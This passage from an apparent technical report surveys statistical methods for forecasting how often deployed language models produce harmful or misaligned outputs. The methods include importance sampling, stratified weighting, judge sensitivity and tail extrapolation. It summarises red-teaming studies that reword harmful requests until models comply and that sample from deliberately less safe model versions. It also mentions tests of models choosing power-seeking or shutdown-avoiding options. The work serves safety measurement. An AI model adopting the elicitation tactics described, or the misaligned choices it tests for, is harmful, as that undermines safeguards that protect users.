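Most of the calculator-hacking error came from the environment, so better queries would not have fixed it. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model on different software from ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Errors from the queries and the environment can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were right.

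The queries in this study were unusually good, though, because they came from the same product and from the model released just before. We therefore can't use the small error from queries to predict the error with hand-written prompts, or after a release that changes what people use the product for. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, and suggest using the most recent conversations available.

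A realistic environment is hardest to build for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had little information, the judge wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original task, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

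Later figures from OpenAI suggest that the environment for ordinary chat has improved as well. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment, although several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance. To forecast changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations instead of comparing a simulation with measured rates. An error in the environment cancels out in this comparison if it changes both models' rates by the same factor, but not if it suppresses a failure in one model more than in the other. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against measured rates because it had since changed the simulation too much.

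### The judge can matter more than the prompts

Two developers could use the same queries and the same environment and still report very different failure rates if they define failure differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They separated each of five public safety benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge, its instructions and its threshold for an unsafe answer. Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded each answer.

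Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The share of answers rated unsafe had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers when the prompts were fixed, compared with 0.099 across sets of prompts when the scorer was fixed. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive.

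Scorers can rate the same answers very differently. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers to the benchmark's prompts unsafe, apparently because it counts almost any answer as a failure. The other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of those answers unsafe. The lowest figure came from the JailbreakBench scorer, which rates an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details.

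The choice of queries still matters. All five benchmarks consist of harmful requests based on AI companies' usage policies, so swapping one for another is a small change compared with moving from harmful requests to everyday chat. The gap between Challenging Prompts and ChatGPT traffic was a factor of 60 for one category and 1,200 for another, far larger than any disagreement between these scorers.

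If a frozen judge like the one Williams and colleagues used is too strict by the same amount before and after release, the forecast can still match the measured rate. But both numbers will overestimate real harm, and nobody can compare them directly with another company's.

The choice of queries also affects how much the scorer matters. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers agreed most about answers to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, whose designers had looked for specific requests with clear answers. They agreed least about answers to HarmEval, whose designers had used an automated filter to select prompts with highly toxic wording. Benchmarks also ranked the models fairly consistently for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy or political campaigning, where it's harder to say when an explanation becomes harmful help. A developer could get more consistent scores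 by keeping only the clear-cut queries, but the test would again have the wrong mix, because real users send plenty of unclear ones.

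## Correcting an evaluation set with the wrong mix of queries

A developer who knows how the mix of queries in a test differs from the mix in deployment can often correct the result without testing again. The developer sorts the queries into strata, which are kinds of query such as ordinary chat or requests for dangerous information, and measures the failure rate in each. The corrected forecast is a weighted sum over the strata:

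failure rate = sum of (stratum's share of deployment × failure rate within the stratum)

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 ordinary queries causes a failure, that 1 in 100 risky queries does, and that 0.1% of deployment queries are risky. Each kind then contributes about 10 failures per million deployment queries, so the true rate is about 20 per million.

| Forecast | Calculation (failures per million) | Result |
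|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the true shares | 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 | 20 |
| Half-risky test, no weights | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10,000 | 5,005 |
| Test without risky queries, no weights | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| Weighted, but with a risky share of 0.5% | 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 10,000 | 60 |

Without weights, the half-risky test gives a forecast 250 times too high. Weighting fixes this only if the shares are accurate. In the last row, a developer who believes that 0.5% of queries are risky, when the truth is 0.1%, gets a forecast three times too high even with the exact failure rates for both strata.

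A developer can easily overestimate the share of risky queries. If a classifier wrongly labels just 0.4% of ordinary queries as risky, a true risky share of 0.1% will look like about 0.5% in the developer's logs. This does no harm if the developer draws the test queries from the same logs and sorts them with the same classifier, because the "risky" test queries will then include the same kind of mislabelled queries, which lower the measured failure rate. But if the risky test queries are hand-written, they include no mislabelled queries, and the overestimate distorts the forecast.

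Outsiders usually don't know each query type's share of deployment use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted by deployment use where they can. This would require a label for each prompt and data on how people use the product.

A developer can also choose test queries that match deployment from the start. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents by labelling 14,603 real coding sessions, choosing 300 with a similar mix of tasks, and narrowing these to 129. The popular benchmark SWE-bench contains too much debugging by comparison. But the narrowing to 129 favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones, so the tasks within a category may not be typical of it. The set is also far too small to measure rare failures, since 129 trials without a failure only support an upper bound of 2.3%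 on the failure rate.

### Testing more risky queries on purpose

A developer sometimes wants the wrong mix because a random sample would contain too few failures for a good estimate. In the example, a random test of 100,000 queries would contain about 100 risky ones and produce about two failures. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, gives roughly 100 positive cases as the requirement for an error of at most 20%. Getting 100 failures here would take about five million random queries.

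The developer can instead test risky queries more often than users send them, as long as it knows the chance of selecting each query. Each query then gets an importance weight, which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. If risky queries make up 0.1% of deployment and half of the test, an ordinary query has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, and a risky query has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. The developer adds up the weights of the queries that failed and divides by the number of queries tested. On average, this gives the true failure rate in deployment.

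The table shows that testing too many risky queries can increase the chance error in the weighted forecast, even though those queries produce the most failures. Each row is a test of 100,000 queries, and the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. The true value being forecast is 20 per million.

| Risky share of test | Expected failures on risky queries | Expected failures on ordinary queries | Standard error (per million) | Effective sample size |
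|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (random test) | 1 | 1 | 14 | 100,000 |
| 3% | 30 | 1 | 10 | 97,200 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | 14 | 50,100 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

The half-risky test produces 250 times as many failures as the random test, but its forecast is no more precise. Half of the failures in deployment come from ordinary queries, and the half-risky test has only half as many ordinary queries as the random test. In about 61% of half-risky tests, no ordinary query fails and the forecast is about 10 failures per million queries. In another 30%, one ordinary query fails and the forecast is about 30 per million.

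Liu derives the best mix, which oversamples each kind of query in proportion to the square root of its failure rate. Risky queries fail 1,000 times as often as ordinary ones, so the developer should test them about 32 times as often as their deployment share implies. This gives the 3% in the table. This test needs about half as many queries as a random one for the same precision.

The saving is much larger if nearly all failures come from a small group of queries that the developer can identify. If ordinary queries never failed, testing only risky ones would need about a thousandth as many queries as random testing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on simple mathematics problems were similarly concentrated. They wrote templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. On a template about juggling balls,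 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions that used the fraction 2/7.

Their method runs a batch of problems, notes which values appear in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next batch. After several rounds, it estimates the failure rate with importance weights. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. But the researchers knew the exact probability of every problem because they wrote the templates. They also left out pairs of templates and models with too few failures to study. A developer with real users doesn't know the exact probability of each query, and may well be most worried about the cases where failures are rare.

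To use the square-root rule, the developer also has to guess the failure rates before measuring them. A small pilot test helps, but *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on dividing a limited testing budget among strata, warns that a developer who trusts early results too much can spend the budget on strata that looked variable only by chance. When failures are rare, a pilot is also likely to miss them. In the example, a pilot of 1,000 ordinary queries would almost certainly show no failures, and a developer who took the failure rate to be zero would stop testing ordinary queries.

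### A few heavy weights

The 99%-risky test gives unreliable forecasts because it depends on a few queries with very large weights. Its 1,000 ordinary queries represent 99.9% of deployment, so each has a weight of about 100. In 99% of such tests, none of these ordinary queries fails, and the forecast is about 10 per million. In nearly all the others, one fails, and the forecast is about 1,000 per million.

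A low effective sample size is a common warning sign for this. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of queries tested if all the weights are equal, and falls towards the number of queries with large weights if a few weights are much larger than the rest. This is why it is about 1,000 in the last row of the table.

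Effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision, because it ignores which queries fail. The half-risky test, for example, has half the effective sample size of the random test but the same precision. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2022) describes the usual formula as an approximation that became popular because it is a simple rule of thumb.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure harmful posts. The system shows both the benefits and the danger of oversampling. It selects posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from another model, then weights each post by the inverse of that probability. For the three policies reported, its samples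 contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as samples drawn by views alone.

They also ran a simulation with 10,000 sampled posts to test how strongly the risk score should affect selection. Using the score directly narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring it narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the posts. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the one from using the score directly, and cut the effective sample size to about 1%.

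When the researchers made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because each post's probability of being selected is still known. The developer in the earlier example believed the wrong risky share, and nothing kept that error from biasing the estimate.

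The calculated interval can be misleading. In an example from Liu, some samples of 1,000 contained no violations from the low-risk group. In those samples, the calculated standard error was 40% too small on average, so the estimate looked most precise when it missed those violations. Liu suggests drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample at random from the whole population. Drawing 10% this way ensures that no weight exceeds 10.

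Weights can also be estimated without sorting queries into hand-made strata. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one, by estimating how common each kind of prompt is in the two sets. Very large weights are still a risk. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* explains that they routinely appear when the source data cover some part of the target poorly. It replaces the most extreme weights with values from a smooth curve, which makes the estimate more stable but can't add information about the poorly covered part.

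### Errors that weights leave in place

If a test contains no risky queries, reweighting can't correct it, because the developer has no failure rate to multiply by the risky queries' 0.1% share. The developer knows only that this rate is between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate is between 10 and 1,010 per million.

A new kind of use is even harder to correct for, because the developer doesn't know its share of queries either. If a model gains the ability to manage bank accounts, the developer can't tell from conversations with the previous model how often people will ask for this or how often it will go wrong. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which studies evaluation before deployment in fields such as healthcare, similarly warns about patients of a kind that could never have appeared in the original data.

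Weighting also works only if the queries within each stratum are like those in deployment. Suppose the risky test queries are old attacks that work 1% of the time, but after release attackers use new ones that work 5% of the time. The weighted forecast is still 20 per million, but the true rate is 60. This error is as large as the one from using the wrong share, and the developer can't detect it by checking the mix, because the mix is correct.

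*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested changes in the mix of requests and in the correct answers, using a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, reweighting could not help because the mix was the same. The developers needed newly labelled examples, and monitoring usually failed to detect small changes of this kind within 2,000 checks.

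Mistakes by the judge also matter more after weighting. If the judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, it adds about 100 failures per million. This raises the result of the unweighted half-risky test from 5,005 to about 5,105, an increase of about 2%, but it raises the weighted forecast from 20 to 120. Dobi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of real violations the judge catches and the false-alarm rate. To use this correction, the developer in the example would have to accurately measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which would require hand-checking a very large number of outputs.

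### Calibrating a biased test against past releases

Reweighting can't correct the mix of queries in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, because conversations that went well had no chance of being selected. But OpenAI knows how often several earlier models failed on these prompts and in ChatGPT. If the two failure rates have a stable relationship, a new model's failure rate on the prompts can predict its failure rate in use.

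Williams and colleagues tried this as a comparison for their deployment simulation. For each category of harmful content, they plotted the rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(ChatGPT rate) = α × log(test rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test rate into each equation. The table compares the resulting estimates with GPT-5.4's measured rate and GPT-5.2's rate, all in failures per 100,000 replies.

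| Category | Calibrated estimate | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
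| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine calibrated estimates were within about a factor of two of the actual rate, even though the test's raw scores can be more than a thousand times too high. The calibrated test was closer than the simulation for violence, self-harm and harassment. But most rates had changed little since GPT-5.2, and assuming no change gave a closer answer than the calibrated test in five of the nine categories. These included extremism, where the calibrated estimate was too low by a factor of about 46, and non-violent wrongdoing, where it was off by a factor of about 16.

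For non-violent wrongdoing, the three earlier models failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of the test prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the researchers added half a failure to every count. Their estimate implies that this turned GPT-5.4's zero into a rate of roughly 0.15%, about 50 times lower than the lowest rate used to fit the line. A single failure on the test would have more than doubled the estimate. For extremism, none of the earlier models failed on any test prompt, so there were no real differences in test results to fit a line to.

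The fitted lines for sexual content and violent crime sloped downwards, which implied that a model with a higher test rate would be safer in use. For sexual content, GPT-5.2 had the lowest test rate of the three earlier models but the highest rate in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.1 had the highest test rate but the lowest rate in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher test rate than any of the three, so its estimated rate in ChatGPT was low, but its measured rate was the highest of the four.

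Three points are too few to show whether such a slope is real. Fitting a straight line means estimating two numbers, its slope and intercept, which leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far the points scatter around it. A 95% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next measured rate. The standard formula for it multiplies the estimated error by about 2 when there are many points and by 12.7 when there are three. Applied to the harassment figures, it gives a range from less than 0.01 failures per 100,000 replies to more than one failure per reply. The harassment estimate was fairly accurate, but the three points gave no reason to expect that it would be.

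More releases would add data points, but only if the test and the judge stay the same. OpenAI had already changed its judges since GPT-5 and had to recalculate that model's scores. The developer could also fit one slope to all nine categories, but that would assume the same relationship holds in each, and two of them slope the opposite way from the rest.

### Failures in one conversation in ten million

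Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for failures too rare for their simulation to find, such as those that occur once in ten million conversations. The developer would replay more of the conversations that seem likely to cause the failure, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues haven't tested this.

Suppose a classifier could pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and that these contained 90% of the failures. Replaying a million of them would produce about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of the same size. To get a million such conversations, the developer would need 100 million logged ones, which is realistic for ChatGPT. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000 would add about ten false alarms, but people could check the resulting 19 or so flagged replies by hand.

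The forecast from the risky group leaves out failures in the other 99% of conversations. If the classifier misses half of the failures instead of a tenth, the forecast will be half the true rate, and the developer will have no way to tell. Replaying a million of the other conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of about three per million on their failure rate, which is 30 times the overall rate the developer wants to measure. The forecast therefore depends on evidence that the classifier finds nearly all the dangerous conversations, including those that trigger failures nobody has seen before.

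*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which Williams and colleagues cite for this proposal, searches for dangerous inputs automatically. It estimated how often random text would make tiny models, with one to four layers, output a particular unlikely word fragment next. Wu and Hilton checked the true probabilities with about four billion random inputs, and they were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling with only 65,536 model runs gave better estimates than random sampling.

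This works only if the search succeeds. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, and the estimate is then zero. Calculating the weights also requires the exact probability of each input. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they generated the text from a formula, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message.

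Selecting from logged conversations avoids the second problem, because the developer sets the selection probabilities. But it limits the test to conversations that people had with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling will also miss a rare danger created by a new ability if old conversations don't bring it out.

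## Estimating how often each query causes a failure

Sampling one output per query is usually best for forecasting the failure rate. Suppose the five invented queries from earlier are equally common kinds of query, so that differences between queries contribute 0.023 to the variance and the sampling of outputs contributes 0.067. If the developer can sample 1,000 outputs, testing 1,000 queries once each gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Testing 100 queries ten times each gives 1.7 points, because the developer sees fewer different queries.

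Forecasts of worst-query risk and behaviour frequency depend on the elicitation probabilities of individual queries, so sampling only one output per query wastes most of the information.

The number of outputs can also change which model looks safer. The table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests that each model in Angell and colleagues' experiment answered harmfully at least once.

| Model | One output (most likely text) | 10,000 sampled outputs |
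|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 outputs per request, it answered more. The small-sample ranking is more relevant to users who ask once, and the large-sample ranking to attackers who keep trying.

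### Sampling the same query many times

The simplest way to estimate an elicitation probability *p* is to sample *k* outputs for the query and divide the number of failures by *k*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as *p*. Reducing it to a tenth of *p* requires about 100 failures, which means sampling about 10,000 outputs if *p* is 1% and a million if *p* is 0.01%.

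Even 10,000 outputs can leave a wide range of plausible failure rates. If ten of them are failures, the estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

Many queries will produce no failures in the sample. A query with a true failure probability of 1% has a 37% chance of producing none in 100 outputs. The method of Jones and colleagues takes the logarithm of each elicitation probability, so it can't use an estimate of zero. When they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku by repeated sampling, they drew 100 outputs per query, and raised this to 500 for any dangerous substance where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. With 10,000 queries, they needed at least a million outputs. They suggest saving money by stopping sampling early for queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

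The recommended number of outputs per prompt is much lower for ordinary benchmarks. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a prompt by one output misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least ten outputs per prompt for deployment decisions. Ten outputs may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but they would miss a failure with a 1% probability about 90% of the time.

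### Calculating the probability of one output

A language model computes a probability for each fragment of text, so a developer can calculate the exact probability of any particular output by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments. This takes a single run of the model and works even for outputs far too rare to find by sampling.

Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their misuse experiments. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, they chose one sentence containing harmful instructions and calculated how likely the model was to answer each query with exactly that sentence.

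The elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of every output the judge would flag, so the probability of one specific sentence can greatly underestimate it. Jones and colleagues point out that the calculation misses instructions that name the same two ingredients in the opposite order, which are equally useful. If a sentence has twelve fragments and the model gives each a 30% chance, the probability of the whole sentence is about one in 1.9 million, even if the model nearly always gives the instructions in some form.

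The result is therefore a lower limit on the elicitation probability, provided the judge would flag the sentence. It could still rank the queries correctly if the sentence made up a similar share of each query's harmful outputs. But a query that asks for a numbered list or an answer in French would score very low however dangerous it was.

Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of just the most informative word, given the query and the part of the sentence before it. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

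The calculation works best when the behaviour is a very short output. Jones and colleagues asked a model two-option questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For these questions, the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option is exactly the elicitation probability. They warn that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect what it does in open-ended tasks.

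### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance weights, which the previous section applied to queries, can also make it cheaper to sample outputs. Angell and colleagues sample from a modified version of the model that fails more often, then weight each output to correct for the change:

estimated *p* = (1/*k*) × sum over the *k* outputs of [(probability under the original model / probability under the modified model) × *h*]

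Here *h* is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 otherwise. Both models compute the probability of every output, so the developer can calculate these weights exactly.

Suppose the original model fails on a query once in 10,000 outputs and the modified one fails half the time. If the modification makes every harmful output 5,000 times as likely, each harmful output gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 outputs from the modified model would contain about 250 failures, giving an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.01%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Sampling from the original model would take five million outputs to reach the same precision.

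The real saving is far smaller, because the modification makes some harmful outputs much more likely than others, and the weights vary. Angell and colleagues searched for a modified version close enough to the original to keep this variation low. They report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested for flattery and made-up facts, using 20 harmless queries for each. The advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

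These comparisons can't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary outputs per query, and Angell and colleagues left out queries whose outputs contained no failures. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling. If the original model fails in a way that the modified one rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may contain no sign of the problem.

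The judge's false alarms can also distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. In the example, the safe outputs have an average weight of about 2, since the modified model produces them half as often as the original does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the error adds about 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's fragment scores with those of a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. For compliance rates below 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original.

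They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using requests the model had refused in all 100 of 100 attempts. The method had to separate the requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. It did this as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs.

Sorting requests correctly is easier than estimating their probabilities, so the figure of 30 isn't directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20. Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew from the unblended less safe model, without the search for a closer one. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and might not hold elsewhere.

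All of these methods need access to the model's internals or to the probabilities it assigns to text fragments, which outsiders often lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the model's responses to estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause a failure, but they warn against reading their results as failure rates in deployment.

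Wu and Hilton's 2024 study also measured a probability over inputs. Its models always produced the most likely next token, so each input had only one possible output. Importance sampling did better than fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extending it to rare outputs, but the fitting method doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure.

ARC, the research organisation behind that study, expects to need this alternative in some cases, such as when a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can trace back to its input. A search would never find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

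The best method also depends on which errors are worse. In tests on similar small models, Parulekar and Liu found that a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty.

### The highest estimates are usually too high

Suppose a developer samples 100 outputs for each of 1,000 queries, all with an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. On average, 366 queries will show no failures, 370 will show one, 185 two, 61 three and 18 four or more. The ten highest estimates will average about 4.4%, and in 99% of such tests all ten will be at least 4%. The queries with these estimates are no riskier than the rest, and rank highest only because their samples happened to contain more failures.

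This is selection error. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest ones favours those that chance has pushed up.

Selection error matters a great deal for the Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the ten highest values. In this example, those are typically three queries with five failures and seven with four. Extending a line through those ten points to a million queries gives a worst-query risk of about 14%, although the true value is 1% for any number of queries. The ten estimates are all too high, and the differences between them create a false upward trend. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method tends to forecast too high even when the scores are exact, so selection error would usually add to an existing bias.

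Real queries differ in risk, which makes the problem smaller. If the riskiest queries each have a 30% true probability of causing a failure and the rest are near zero, an error of a few percentage points hardly matters. The problem is worst when all the probabilities are low and each query is sampled only a few times, which is likely for a model that has passed its tests.

The same thing happens on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define the bias at a given rank as how far, on average, the observed score of whichever model takes that rank exceeds its true score. For closely matched models, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the tasks, ranking the models again, and measuring how far each winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale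 this gap down to estimate the bias on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high.

A test of the correction used half of the tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A developer can use fresh outputs in the same way. In the example, 100 new outputs for each of the ten selected queries would give estimates that average about 1%. But retesting only the selected queries can't find a risky query that the first round missed. A query with a true failure probability of 5% has about a 4% chance of producing at most one failure in 100 outputs, in which case it probably wouldn't be selected. The developer could reduce this risk by retesting the top 100 queries instead of the top ten.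 Generating 10,000 new outputs per query would bring the total to 1.1 million, compared with ten million for testing all 1,000 queries that thoroughly.

Another remedy uses the results for all the queries to correct each one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, warn against treating the observed shares as exact when there are few outputs per query. They instead assume that the true probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and choose the parameters that best explain all the counts together. After *x* failures in *k* outputs, the estimate for a query is:

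(α + *x*) / (α + β + *k*)

With α = 1 and β = 99, for instance, five failures in 100 outputs give an estimate of 3% instead of 5%, and no failures give 0.5% instead of zero. This deals with both zero counts and selection error. In the example where every query has the same probability, the counts vary only as much as chance predicts, so the fitted curve would be very narrow and pull nearly every estimate close to 1%.

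The disadvantage is that the correction depends on the shape of the beta distribution, which might fit badly for the few riskiest queries. The forecast depends on those queries, but most of the data come from ordinary ones. If a small group of queries is far more dangerous than the rest, the formula could lower their estimates too much.

### Rewording the query

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewrites weren't meant to trick the model being tested, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewrite most likely to get a harmful answer.

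Picking the highest of 25 estimates can introduce selection error, but Angell and colleagues also sampled 100 outputs from the original models for each chosen wording, covering 100 of the requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

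The effect is therefore real, although a typical rewrite would change the result less than the worst of the 25 did. Some rewrites also changed the meaning slightly. For example, one dropped the word "trick" from a request for help with a dishonest credit-card dispute, which may have made the request look more innocent.

A test with one wording per request can therefore badly underestimate how often the model will fail when users ask for the same thing in their own words. Similar-looking versions of a prompt may also carry very different risks, since a model might refuse all 25 when each is tried once, even if one has an elicitation probability thousands of times higher than another. Angell and colleagues conclude that a single query is a poor guide to deployment, and they combine the estimates for many wordings to forecast the risk from unseen ones.

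### Rewording the judge's instructions

Small changes in the judge's instructions can also affect the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

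Some versions had the judge assess each claim separately, and others had it give an overall verdict. Some also gave it an expert role. These differences mattered less than the exact phrasing. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points among three versions with the same structure and kind of role.

The effect varied widely across models and categories. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Among categories, copyright had the largest range, 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The choice of wording changed the rate for chemical and biological requests by up to 4.3 points, which is large relative to their average rate of 5.5%. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 versions, but models in the middle of the ranking often changed places.

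Zhang had no human ratings to compare with the judge's, so the study can't show which version is most accurate. Averaging several judges' verdicts would at least make the result depend less on one choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzes AILuminate, another safety benchmark, and attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings to the choice of judge and a further 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular answers. Averaging divides both parts by the number of judges, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share.

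Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found large effects from the scorer when they compared scorers and prompts, but they measured these effects across whole benchmarks. The effect on a single query could be even larger. If nearly all of a query's outputs are borderline, a slightly stricter judge could raise its elicitation probability from near 0% to near 100%. A forecast based on the ten highest elicitation probabilities could then depend on different queries, even though the model and its outputs were the same.

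## Extrapolating from the riskiest queries tested

The riskiest of 1,000 queries is usually riskier than the riskiest of 100. In their Gumbel-tail method, Jones and colleagues measure how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise within the evaluation set and assume that the same pattern continues in a much larger deployment.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.00001, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.001. The probability rises 100-fold as the queries become ten times rarer. It can't keep rising at this rate, because two more such steps would give a probability of 10. The method therefore converts the probabilities to a scale with no upper limit and fits a straight line to the converted values.

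### Fitting and extending the line

The method has five steps, in which log means the natural logarithm:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Higher probabilities get higher scores, so 0.00001 becomes −2.44, 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
2. Rank the scores. For the *i*-th highest of *m* scores, estimate *S*, the share of all queries that would score higher, as *i*/(*m* + 1).
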